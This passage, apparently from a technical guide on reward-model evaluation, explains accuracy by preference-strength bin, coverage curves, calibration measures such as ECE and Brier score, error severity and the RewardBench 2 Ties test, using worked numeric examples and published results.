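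The numbers assigned to the grades are also somewhat arbitrary. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists training methods that treat four grades as score gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 0, or as probabilities of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, with no model of how people choose a grade. The paper's own method learns from the data where to place the cut-offs on the latent gap, so "slightly better" might cover a narrow range and "better" a wide one. For an evaluation, it is safest to treat the grades as ordered categories and not average them.

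Another way to measure the strength of a preference is to rate each answer separately and subtract one rating from the other. This allows comparisons between answers that nobody has judged side by side, but the difference includes the noise from both ratings. If the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1.1, so two equally good answers will often be rated a full point apart. The problem is worse for some qualities than for others. *Poolwise* (2026) puts the reliability of a single rater in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, at 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.26 for coherence. On the usual definition of reliability, about three quarters of the variation in a single rater's coherence ratings is noise.

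Researchers can measure the share of annotators who agree without asking them an extra question. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compared agreement with other signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. They trained reward models to give larger score gaps to pairs with a stronger signal. Using agreement as the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Using annotators' own ratings of a preference as "clear" or "slight" raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, and response time didn't help. The comparison favours agreement somewhat, because it pools four people's judgments while each stated strength comes from one person.

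Agreement has two weaknesses. It is coarse when there are few annotators. If people are evenly divided on a pair, three annotators will still be unanimous one time in four, and four will be one time in eight. Agreement also measures how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, everyone may choose the correct one even if none of them cares about the difference. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, know of no systematic study of how well disagreement tracks the difference in quality.

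Finally, an evaluator can fit Bradley-Terry scores to the human choices and measure preference strength by the difference between two answers' scores. A difference of 0.2 means that people choose the higher-scoring answer 55% of the time, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. But the fit needs several comparisons per answer, linked to one another, and most preference datasets use each answer in only one comparison. The assumption behind the scores can also fail. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that it holds if the winning answer is generated independently of the losing one, given the prompt. They warn that it may fail when someone makes one answer by editing the other, as in tests with planted errors.

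### Computing the accuracy of each bin

The evaluator should fix the bins before looking at any model's results, since choosing them afterwards makes it easy to find a bin in which a favoured model leads. Graded labels and vote splits already come in bins. For rating differences or fitted scores, four bins with equal numbers of pairs work well. Pairs with a label of 0 have no preferred answer, so they can't count towards accuracy, but the evaluator should report how many there were.

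Each bin needs its number of pairs, its accuracy and a 95% interval computed by resampling prompts, as for the overall accuracy. Small bins give imprecise estimates. At 75% accuracy, an interval of plus or minus five points requires about 290 independent pairs, so neighbouring grades may need to be merged.

Each bin's accuracy also needs its own ceiling, because 66% can be excellent on near-ties and terrible on clear cases. The range given earlier for a whole test set, from a to ½ + ½√(2a − 1), also works for a single bin if a is the agreement rate on that bin's pairs. The agreement rate must come from people whose labels did not decide which pairs entered the bin. For a filtered dataset such as HelpSteer3, this means collecting new labels for a sample of pairs, ideally including some that the filter removed.

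### Two models with the same total

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs of responses, and annotators marked the preferred response "much better" in 200 pairs, "better" in 300 and "slightly better" in 500. Suppose also that we evaluate two hypothetical reward models on these pairs.

| Bin | Pairs | Agreement between two annotators | Range for the ceiling | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
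| Much better | 200 | 92% | 92–96% | 95% ± 3.0 | 80% ± 5.5 |
| Better | 300 | 70% | 70–82% | 80% ± 4.5 | 76% ± 4.8 |
| Slightly better | 500 | 57% | 57–69% | 58% ± 4.3 | 66.4% ± 4.1 |
| All | 1,000 | 68% | 68–78% | 72% ± 2.8 | 72% ± 2.8 |

Model A ranks 190 clear pairs, 240 middle pairs and 290 slight pairs correctly, and model B ranks 160, 228 and 332 correctly, so both get 720 out of 1,000. A is close to the best possible accuracy on the clear pairs but not far above chance on the slight ones. B gets one in five clear pairs wrong but does about as well as possible on the slight ones. The differences on the clear and slight pairs are too large to be chance. The 4-point difference on the middle pairs could be chance, and the evaluator would need the paired test to find out.

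Comparing scores with the ceilings can also show that an assumption about how close the pairs are is wrong. If every "slightly better" pair had a latent gap of 0.2, no model could expect to score more than 55% against single labels. Model B's score of 66.4% would be strong evidence that many of the gaps are wider.

Which model is better depends on the mix of pairs it will score. As with domains, the evaluator can estimate accuracy on a different mix by weighting the accuracy in each bin by that bin's share of the mix.

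| Much better / better / slightly better | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 30 / 50 (the test set) | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| 5 / 15 / 80 | 63.2% | 68.5% |

On the same test results, model A is seven points ahead with one mix and five points behind with another. The margin of error also changes with the mix. In the last row it is about 3.5 points for each model, because the accuracy there depends almost entirely on the 500 slight pairs.

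Reweighting assumes that a model's accuracy within a bin stays the same in the new setting. This is plausible if the prompts and the writers of the answers are similar, but less so if the "slightly better" pairs compare two weak answers in the test set and two good ones in the new setting.

### Llama 2 and later breakdowns

The best-known breakdown of this kind comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of open chat models. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, tested both on its own held-out pairs, and grouped the results by how strongly annotators preferred the winner. All figures are accuracies in percent.

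| Test pairs | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

Accuracy falls steadily in every row as the preference gets weaker, and it is barely above chance in the weakest bin. Each reward model averages about 64% on its own kind of test, but on pairs with a significantly better answer, the safety model gets 94.3% and the helpfulness model only 80.7%. So the helpfulness model was wrong more than three times as often on the pairs that should have been easiest.

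The two models also differ most on pairs with strong preferences. On the helpfulness pairs, the accuracy gap between them is 16.1 points in the strongest bin and 2.5 points in the weakest. On a test set of mostly near-ties, they would have looked almost equally good at judging helpfulness.

The paper emphasises that accuracy on the more distinct pairs matters most for improving the chat model. This is reasonable, but the table can't support it because it covers only how accurately the reward models rank pairs, not how policies trained with them perform. The table also omits the number of pairs in each bin, so readers can't compute confidence intervals.

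Some newer results group pairs by difficulty levels that can be mistaken for preference strength. RM-Bench calls a pair easy when the right answer is also the longer or more heavily formatted one, and hard when the wrong answer has that advantage. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on their English pairs and another on their multilingual pairs. The English model was more accurate on easy pairs (92.1% to 86.5%), and the multilingual model was more accurate on hard ones (80.0% to 71.1%). Real models can therefore rank differently in different bins, much as A and B do, although here the cause is how they respond to style.

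Reward models can also be tested on whether they predict how strongly people preferred the winner. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, each graded for strength of preference. Their best method predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of the pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%. The best results from reward models trained in older ways, with the cut-offs between grades fitted afterwards, were 16.1% and 48.7%. Even a reward model trained for this purpose therefore gives only a rough idea of how strongly people prefer an answer.

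### The pairs with the smallest gaps

A reward model may do badly on close pairs for two reasons. People's choices between close answers are noisy, so the labels limit the accuracy. The model's scores are also imprecise, and a small error is enough to reverse the ranking when the gap is small. Human data mix the two effects, but a simulation with known true scores can isolate the second.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a reward model's accuracy is at least the share of pairs for which the true gap between the two answers exceeds the model's error in estimating it. If the error is no larger than the gap, the model can't get the order wrong. For example, an error of 0.3 can't reverse a true gap of 1, but it can reverse a gap of 0.2.

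To test the idea, they created 16 random items that served as both prompts and answers, and used a small neural network to assign the true scores. They drew training pairs from a Bradley-Terry model with these scores and trained a second network on them. Then they repeated the experiment with scores that kept the same order but were equally spaced, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. They compared how often the trained networks recovered the true order, averaging over five runs.

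Spreading out the scores raised accuracy, especially with few training pairs. The benefit was largest on the 10% and 30% of pairs with the smallest true gaps, where the network needed much less data to reach the same accuracy. The overall advantage shrank with enough data.

This problem is tiny and artificial, and accuracy is measured against the true order, which is unknown for real answers. But the result suggests that low accuracy on close pairs isn't always the annotators' fault. More training pairs may help a reward model that is well below the ceiling in its weakest bin, but they won't help one that is already at the ceiling.

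### The argument that errors on clear pairs matter most

Brocai and Becker argue that evaluators pay too much attention to close pairs. They consider language models that judge texts two at a time so that many verdicts can be combined into a ranking. Common measures such as pairwise agreement weight every pair equally, which they think is a mistake.

The argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model, where a latent gap of Δ makes the better text e^Δ times as likely to win as to lose. The logarithms of the two probabilities differ by Δ, so reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by Δ. A reversal at a gap of 3 therefore changes it 15 times as much as one at a gap of 0.2. Reversals at small gaps are expected from noise and tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A reversal at a large gap is strong evidence that the judge is wrong, and such errors tend to push a text's score in one direction.

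They tested the consequences in a simulation, drawing the strengths of the texts from a normal distribution and generating human choices from the Bradley-Terry model. Then they created judges that all agreed with the human choice in exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where they disagreed. Some judges' disagreements were spread evenly over all pairs, while others' were concentrated on pairs of texts that were far apart in strength. Although every judge had the same agreement rate, their final rankings became much less accurate as more of their disagreements fell on pairs that were far apart.

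The result held under several changes to the set-up. It was stronger when the strengths followed a uniform distribution, which has fewer close pairs. It was weaker when the judges chose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing with people. It also weakened as overall agreement rose, because all the judges then came close to a perfect ranking.

That last change matters for reward models, many of which agree with people more than 60% of the time. The most extreme judges in the simulation are also rather strange. If 40% of all verdicts are errors and they all fall on the more distant half of the pairs, the judge must be wrong on 80% of that half. Such a judge would rank texts nearly backwards whenever the difference was obvious. The simulation proves that the location of errors can matter a great deal, but it probably exaggerates how much it matters between two competent reward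 models. (Brocai and Becker also tested six real judges on human-rated texts, with the two texts in both orders, but that experiment is about consistency.)

### The case for close pairs

The opposing argument is that a reward model in use seldom compares answers that are far apart in quality, because they come from one policy. Meta collected its Llama 2 test pairs from its own chat models. If the averages in its table are taken over pairs, annotators must have rated more than half of the safety pairs "slightly better" or weaker, because any other mix of the four bins would give an average accuracy above 64.5%.

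When a reward model selects the best of several answers, the comparisons that decide the result are even closer. If a policy's answer quality follows a normal distribution, two random answers differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the best and second-best of 16 differ by only 0.48. A reward model that can't rank close answers will often miss the best one. Brocai and Becker partly agree, since they expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and the systems being compared become more alike.

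Both arguments can be right, because the damage depends on how much each mistake costs and how often it happens. Models A and B make it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose the latent gaps in the three bins are 3.1, 1.5 and 0.8, which correspond to the upper ends of the ceilings in the table. Some of the models' apparent errors are then really noise in the labels. If a model picks the truly better answer with probability c, and a human label does so with probability q, the measured accuracy is

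accuracy = cq + (1 − c)(1 − q)

provided that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. Solving for c gives the number of true mistakes, and multiplying each mistake by its latent gap gives the total quality lost by choosing the worse answer.

| Much better / better / slightly better | True mistakes per 1,000 pairs, A | True mistakes, B | Quality lost, A | Quality lost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
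| 20 / 30 / 50 | 155 | 96 | 133 | 175 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 70 | 127 | 70 | 318 |
| 5 / 15 / 80 | 236 | 77 | 193 | 91 |

On the original mix, A makes far more true mistakes than B but loses less quality, because nearly all of its mistakes are between answers of similar worth. This illustrates Brocai and Becker's point, and the equal accuracies of 72% don't show it. But when 80% of the pairs are close, A loses more than twice as much quality as B, because it now makes so many mistakes, even though each one still loses little quality.

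The calculation treats each pair as a separate choice, so it understates the harm that errors on clear pairs can do in best-of-N selection. Suppose eight of 16 answers are clearly bad, and each has a 5% chance of outscoring the best answer. If these events were independent, at least one bad answer would outscore the best one 34% of the time. At a 20% error rate, this would happen 83% of the time. The real damage is smaller because the errors overlap and a bad answer must also outscore all the other good ones to be selected. Still, best-of-N selection tends to pick bad answers that the reward model overrates, and a larger N makes such answers more likely to appear. If a reward model regularly makes this kind of error, good results on close pairs are of little use.

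To estimate its own mix of clear and close pairs, a team can draw a few hundred pairs of answers from its current policy, ask annotators to grade them on the same scale as the test set, and reweight the bins to match. The team needs to repeat the grading as training goes on, because the mix may change as the policy's answers do.

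## Accuracy on the pairs where the model is confident

The score gap can measure a reward model's confidence. If accuracy is higher on pairs with wide gaps than on pairs with narrow ones, a team can accept the model's rankings of new pairs with wide gaps and ask people to judge the rest. Preference strength can't be used this way because it comes from human labels, which new pairs don't have yet.

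### Accuracy and coverage

The evaluator needs only the saved scores and labels:

1. For every test pair, compute the absolute score gap |s_A − s_B|, where A and B are the two answers in either order.
2. Sort the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest.
3. For each k from 1 to N, keep the first k pairs. Coverage is k / N, and accuracy is the share of those k pairs that the model ranks correctly.
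4. Plot accuracy against coverage.

The curve ends at the headline accuracy, where coverage is 100%. Accuracy rises as coverage falls if the model is right more often on pairs with larger gaps, and stays flat apart from noise if gap size is unrelated to correctness.

A pairwise judge that returns only a verdict has no score gap. The evaluator can instead measure confidence by the probability the judge assigns to its verdict, or by how often repeated runs agree. The evaluator should correct any position effect before filtering pairs by confidence.

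Suppose models C and D each rank 720 of 1,000 pairs correctly.

| Pairs, sorted by each model's own gaps | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 500 widest gaps | 420 correct (84%) | 370 correct (74%) |
| 500 narrowest gaps | 300 correct (60%) | 350 correct (70%) |
| All 1,000 | 720 correct (72%) | 720 correct (72%) |

Model C's gaps show which verdicts to trust. Model D's gaps barely do, and its 4-point difference between the halves could easily be chance.

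Suppose the team keeps each model's verdicts on its wide-gap half and has people judge the other half. If people match the test labels on 90% of those pairs, the combined accuracy is 87% with model C and 82% with model D. But pairs with a narrow score gap may also be hard for people to judge. If people match the labels on only 70% of them, the totals are 77% and 72%. The team using model D would then have paid for 500 human judgments without improving its accuracy.

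The area under the error curve summarises the whole curve in one number. If e_k is the share of errors among the k pairs with the widest gaps,

area = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_N) / N

and lower is better. A model whose gaps carry no information has an expected area equal to its overall error rate e, here 0.28. If every error came after every correct verdict in the sorted list, the area would be about e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e), or 0.043. With errors spread evenly within each half, model C's area is 0.197 and model D's is 0.266.

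The uninformative value of the area and its best possible value both depend on the error rate, so areas aren't directly comparable between models with different accuracy. One solution is to report how far the area lies from the uninformative value towards the best possible one, as a percentage of the distance between them. This is 35% for model C and 6% for model D.

The area under the curve depends most on the pairs where the model is most confident. With 1,000 pairs, an error on the most confident pair adds about 11 times as much as an error on the 500th. The start of the curve is also the noisiest part. At 10% coverage only 100 pairs remain, so an accuracy of 84% has a margin of error of 7 points. Resampling by prompt gives a confidence interval for the area or for any point on the curve, provided the evaluator sorts the pairs again in each resample.

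In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a curve from real models. They trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 186,000 chatbot answers, using each user's next message as evidence of how satisfied the user was. The labels run from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction), and the reward model's score is its expected level on this scale.

Peng and colleagues then tested the approach on the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench. Accuracy on all the pairs was 77.0% for the smaller model and 78.4% for the larger one. Keeping only pairs with a gap above 0.2 left about half of them and raised accuracy to 87%, so accuracy on the discarded half must have been roughly 67% to 70%. Verdicts with larger gaps are clearly more reliable, but discarding the other pairs would lose many correct verdicts. They suggest passing those pairs to stronger language models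 or human experts, but leave this for future work.

### Mistakes that distort the curve

The most serious mistake is to filter on the signed gap, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. This gap is negative whenever the model is wrong, so any threshold of zero or more removes every error. In the earlier example of four pairs, the signed gaps were 1.6, 0.1, −0.9 and 0. Keeping pairs with a signed gap above 0.5 leaves only the first, for an accuracy of 100%, while keeping pairs with an absolute gap above 0.5 leaves the first and third, for an accuracy of 50%.

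Filtering pairs by the signed margin (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's) is a mistake that is easy to spot in results, because accuracy is 100% at every positive threshold. It is harder to spot in a description. The caption to the curve in *WildReward* refers to the "chosen-rejected score margin", but 87% accuracy is possible only if the team ignored the sign. A filter based on the signed margin also can't work in use, because nobody knows which answer is preferred.

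Thresholds on raw gaps also don't transfer between models. *WildReward* scores range from 1 to 4, so the largest possible gap is 3. An ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer's outputs are unbounded, and a threshold of 0.2 might remove hardly any of its pairs. When Malik and colleagues compared how reward models treat different language models' answers, they converted the scores to ranks because the raw values weren't comparable.

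Comparing models' coverage curves at equal coverage avoids the problem of different score scales. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 10 multiplies every gap by 10, so the order of the pairs by gap size and the curve stay the same. Other transformations can change the curve, even if they preserve the ranking of the responses. Suppose one pair has scores of 5 and 3, a gap of 2, and another has scores of 0.5 and −0.5, a gap of 1. After the logistic function maps the scores to the range from 0 to 1, the gaps are 0.04 and 0.24, so the model now appears more confident about the second pair. A team that transforms its scores before use should draw the curve from the transformed scores.

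A team that wants a fixed threshold should choose it on one set of prompts and report accuracy and coverage on another. If a threshold keeps 300 pairs and the true accuracy on such pairs is 87%, the measured accuracy will still reach 90% about 7% of the time, and trying many thresholds makes such an overestimate more likely. To be reasonably sure that true accuracy is at least 90%, the team would need to measure about 93% on 300 fresh pairs. It should also track coverage in use. If the policy's answers resemble one another more than the test answers did, the score gaps will probably be narrower, and more pairs will fall below the threshold and go to people.

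The pairs that a confidence filter keeps are easier than the full set, so an accuracy of 84% at 50% coverage doesn't mean that the model would get 84% on new, unfiltered pairs. The filter may also change the mix of subjects. On RM-Bench, the smaller *WildReward* model was right on 90.4% of the pairs where the correct answer was a refusal, but on only 65.8% of the coding pairs. A filter that kept mostly refusal pairs would raise accuracy while leaving most of the coding pairs for people to judge. Evaluators should therefore report how many pairs remain in each domain and at each preference strength.

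Comparing two models at equal coverage doesn't remove this problem, because each model is confident on a different set of pairs. If the team has a fixed plan for the remaining pairs, such as asking three annotators, it can instead compare the overall accuracy of each model combined with that plan.

### Turning score gaps into probabilities

A model can have a good coverage curve even if the probabilities implied by its score gaps are wrong. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the model is right. For a Bradley-Terry scorer, the implied confidence in its verdict is c = σ(|s_A − s_B|), which runs from 50% to 100%. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts with 80% confidence are correct.

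Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the disagreement. The evaluator groups the pairs into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the absolute differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

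Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c_i − z_i)²

where z_i is 1 if the verdict on pair i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower values are better for both measures.

Platt scaling is a simple way to correct badly calibrated confidence. It replaces σ(gap) with σ(a × gap + b), using the values of a and b that maximize the probability of the observed outcomes on separate labelled pairs.

With preference pairs, the evaluator has to be careful about what the fit predicts. If the gap is always preferred minus rejected, every example has the same outcome, since the preferred answer is by definition the one that people chose. The fit can then make b as large as it likes and declare every outcome certain. Setting b to 0 avoids this. The evaluator chooses the value of a that minimises the average of

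−log σ(a × (s⁺ − s⁻))

and then uses σ(a × |s_A − s_B|) as the confidence in each verdict. This form also guarantees that the probabilities for A and B add up to 1, whichever answer comes first in the subtraction.

An evaluator who wants to keep b can order each pair without using the label, subtract the second answer's score from the first's, and predict whether people preferred the first answer. The evaluator can also use the absolute gap to predict whether the verdict is right, but this can give a confidence below 50% when the gap is small. Peng and colleagues include b in their formula and describe the gap as the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. Fitting the formula to the gap as described would fail, so they presumably used the absolute gap or a fixed order.

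Models C and D show how the two measures can disagree. Suppose all of model C's wide gaps are 3 and all of its narrow gaps are 0.6, which imply confidences of 95% and 65%. Fitting only a gives a = 0.56. The table compares model C with a version of model D that is perfectly calibrated in both halves.

| Confidence on wide-gap and narrow-gap pairs | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model C, unscaled: 95% and 65% | 7.9 points | 0.195 |
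| Model C after Platt scaling: 84% and 58% | 1.0 point | 0.187 |
| Model D, perfectly calibrated: 74% and 70% | 0 | 0.201 |
| Either model, with 72% on every pair | 0 | 0.202 |

Platt scaling removes most of model C's calibration error without changing its verdicts or its coverage curve. But model D still has a better ECE than model C, and a constant confidence of 72% has a perfect ECE even though it can't help identify which pairs need a second opinion. Model C has the best Brier score because that metric also depends on how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Evaluators who report ECE should therefore also report the coverage curve.

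Chance also pushes ECE above zero. With 1,000 pairs split evenly among ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy near 72% in every bin would have an ECE of about 3.6 points on average. A simple simulation, with outcomes drawn from the model's confidences, shows how large an ECE to expect from chance alone.

Peng and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on half of the RM-Bench pairs and tested it on the other half. Their reward model had an ECE of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model. Both figures presumably describe rescaled gaps, so they don't measure how well calibrated the raw scores were. ArmoRM was also less accurate on these pairs, at 71.5%, which complicates the comparison.

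The two halves of a benchmark contain similar prompts and answers, so this test doesn't show whether calibration holds when either changes. In 2023, LeVine and colleagues found that calibration fails differently with unfamiliar prompts than with unfamiliar answers. The distinction matters for reinforcement learning, which can keep the same prompts but steadily changes the answers. A team that relies on calibrated confidence should check it again on pairs from the current policy and refit *a* if necessary.

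Calibration on pairs also doesn't show whether a single answer is good enough to send to a user. That requires scores that mean the same thing across prompts. Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 held-out chatbot answers. They measured how often an answer with positive user feedback scored higher than one with negative feedback from a different conversation. Their models did much better than several reward models trained on preference pairs. But the test labels came from the same source and largely the same process as the labels used to train Peng and colleagues' models, which gave those models an advantage.

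### Why more accurate models look better calibrated

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, prove that higher accuracy can improve the Brier score by itself. They imagine two models with the same distribution of confidence on their right answers and the same distribution on their wrong ones. The models differ only in their accuracy, a. Let L₁ be the mean squared error on right answers, (1 − c)², and L₀ the mean squared error on wrong answers, c². Then

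Brier score = a × L₁ + (1 − a) × L₀

This is linear in a and decreases whenever L₁ is smaller than L₀. For example, if both models are 90% confident on every pair, the Brier score is 0.25 at 70% accuracy and 0.17 at 80%. ECE also falls, from 20 points to 10, although the more accurate model's confidence is no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The proof doesn't require L₁ to be smaller, but for a reward model it practically always is, because confidence in a pairwise verdict, σ(|gap|), is never below 50%. The squared error is therefore at most 0.25 when the verdict is right and at least 0.25 when it is wrong.

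Real models rarely have identical confidence distributions, so a more accurate model can still have a worse Brier score. Yang and colleagues studied how much accuracy matters in practice, using language models that answered questions and then estimated how likely their answers were to be right. Across 40 comparisons on five benchmarks, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67. They didn't test reward models, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

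They propose several ways to control for accuracy, and two of them suit reward models well. One is to compare two models only on the pairs that both get right or both get wrong. In their experiments, this kept a median of 78% of the examples. The other is to keep all the examples but reweight one model's results to match the other's accuracy. To compare a model with 80% accuracy to one with 70%, the evaluator weights each of the more accurate model's right verdicts by 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 and each of its wrong verdicts by 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, then computes ECE or the Brier score with those weights.

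A third control has both models assess the same pool of answers, as reward models already do, instead of only their own answers. In the question-answering experiments, at least one of the three controls reversed the original ECE ranking in about 72% of 120 cases.

These corrections are only for comparing how trustworthy each model's confidence is, apart from its accuracy. A team choosing one model to use shouldn't correct for accuracy, since fewer errors are a benefit. The uncorrected Brier score is a reasonable overall measure for that choice, but a better score isn't evidence of better calibration.

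*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model that assigns a probability to each whole-number score from 1 to 9. A second version also learns from labels that mark answers as bad, normal or good. Training moves its probability towards 1–3 for bad answers, 4–6 for normal ones and 7–9 for good ones. The paper's calibration test on RewardBench grouped the scores into the same three ranges.

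| Model, 32 billion parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, the starting model | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Trained on preference pairs | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| Trained with quality labels as well | 90.90% | 5.18% |

Accuracy and calibration improve together, so the gain in accuracy could explain some of the drop in ECE. Yang and colleagues derive that the difference in ECE equals the difference in accuracy times a factor if both models are overconfident in every bin and share the same confidence distribution on right answers and the same one on wrong answers. That factor is at most 1 if confidence is at least as high on right answers as on wrong ones. Under these assumptions, the first step's 11.5-point gain in accuracy can't explain the whole 16.1-point drop in ECE, but the second step's 9.9-point gain could explain all of its 5.4-point drop.

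The accuracies in the table don't appear to be pairwise accuracies. In its main results, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that the version trained on pairs ranks 91.3% of RewardBench pairs correctly and the version with quality labels 88.9%. The quality labels seem to have helped the model assign single answers to the right quality level but to have made it slightly worse at ranking pairs. A low ECE for quality levels is useful to a team that wants to reject bad answers outright, but it doesn't show that the score gaps are well calibrated.

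### How large the errors are

Reward models can also differ in the size of the score gap on pairs they rank wrongly. An error with a gap of 0.1 may do little harm in reinforcement learning, while one with a gap of 10 strongly rewards the worse answer. Afsharrad and colleagues measured this gap for two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on HelpSteer2, one with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and the other with their ordinal method, which learns cut-offs between preference grades.

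| On RewardBench | Bradley-Terry | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pairs | 433 | 282 |
| Mean gap on wrong pairs | 3.827 | 0.501 |
| Largest gap on a wrong pair | About 20 | About 2.5 |

The paper compares raw scores, so the 87% fall in the mean gap may reflect a difference in scale rather than the dramatic improvement in the severity of errors that the paper describes. Dividing all of the Bradley-Terry model's scores by 7.6 would produce the same fall without correcting any errors.

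The scales probably differ. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that, without a penalty on the cut-offs, a model that already places every training pair in the right grade can keep lowering its training loss by making the scores and cut-offs ever larger. They therefore penalise large cut-offs, which also holds the scores down. When they trained the ordinal method with this penalty on another dataset, preferred answers in the evaluation data scored around 0 to 2 and rejected ones around −1 to −2, a scale on which an error with a gap of 20 is hardly possible. The Bradley-Terry model had no cut-offs, so this penalty could not hold its scores down.

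The fall from 433 errors to 282 doesn't depend on scale and is a real improvement on this benchmark. To check whether the remaining errors are also less severe, an evaluator could divide each model's mean gap on wrong pairs by its mean absolute gap on right pairs. If the mean gap on right pairs were 7.7 for the Bradley-Terry model and 1 for the ordinal model, both ratios would be 0.5, and the apparent improvement in severity would come entirely from scale. If the ordinal model's mean gap on right pairs were 3 instead, its ratio would be 0.17, which would be good evidence for the paper's claim.

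Another method is to fit Platt scaling to each model on separate pairs and compare the models' mean confidence on their wrong verdicts. The evaluator can also count how many of each model's errors fall among the 10% of pairs with its widest gaps, which needs no fitting.

The raw size of the scores still matters if the team plans to use them without rescaling, because smaller scores weaken the optimisation at the same penalty weight β. Small errors may then do less damage, but correct rankings will also have less influence. If the team rescales rewards to a standard spread before training, the raw size no longer matters.

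Small gaps also don't prove Afsharrad and colleagues' conclusion that the errors fall on ambiguous pairs. RewardBench doesn't grade preference strength, so checking this would require a test set that does.

### Gaps between equally good answers

Ordinary test sets leave out pairs with no preferred answer, so they can't show whether a reward model favours one answer when neither is better. Malik and colleagues added the Ties domain to RewardBench 2 to test this. One of its 102 prompts asks for a colour of the rainbow. There are seven right answers and any number of wrong ones, and a good reward model should score the right answers close together and well above the rest.

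The Ties score is a weighted combination of two tests. The accuracy test requires every right answer to score higher than every wrong one. The other asks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. If we measure the gap between right and wrong from the lowest right answer to the highest wrong one, the condition is

lowest right − highest wrong > highest right − lowest right

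Here are invented scores from two reward models for four answers.

| Answer | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Red (right) | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Green (right) | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Violet (right) | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Gap between right and wrong | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Gap among right answers | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Both models pass the accuracy test, but only model E passes the gap test, because model F prefers red to violet far more strongly than it prefers violet to brown. If a team used model F in reinforcement learning, the policy would learn to answer "red" nearly every time. Malik and colleagues give this as the reason for the gap test, arguing that training should push harder towards correctness than towards one particular correct answer.

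Unlike the mean gap on wrong pairs, the Ties score doesn't depend on scale, but prompts with more right answers are harder to pass because the highest and lowest scores among those answers tend to be further apart. If the scores of equally good answers vary at random around the same value, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations for two answers and 2.7 for seven.

Coarse scores can make the gap test easier to pass. Malik and colleagues found that prompted language models often give several answers the same whole-number rating. These ties lower a model's score on most of the benchmark, but ties between right answers help it in the Ties domain. For example, a model that rates every colour of the rainbow 10 and brown 9 passes because the gap among the right answers is 0.

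Two versions of LMUnit, a language model used as a judge, have the highest Ties scores in the main results table (90.6 and 90.1), but neither leads the table overall. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scores 96.6 on Focus but only 67.4 on Ties, so a model that reliably detects off-topic answers can still score poorly on Ties.

Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, the larger ones had higher Ties scores. With the same combined training data, going from the 8- to the 70-billion-parameter version of the base model raised the score from 60.6 to 83.1 for Tulu 3 SFT and from 76.4 to 88.3 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. Training data sometimes mattered as much. The best reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both.

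The Ties score is based on only 102 prompts, so small differences in it mean little. A pass rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points, and the published figures also come from the best of several training runs. A team that cares about varied answers can easily extend the test by writing prompts from its own field, each with several clearly right answers and several clearly wrong ones.

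## Testing whether the order of the answers changes the verdict

The swap test checks whether a pairwise judge favours one position in the input by having the model judge every pair twice, once in each order. Running each pair in only one order can't reveal this bias, because the judge gets full credit whenever the preferred answer happens to be in the position it favours.

### The four outcomes of a swap test

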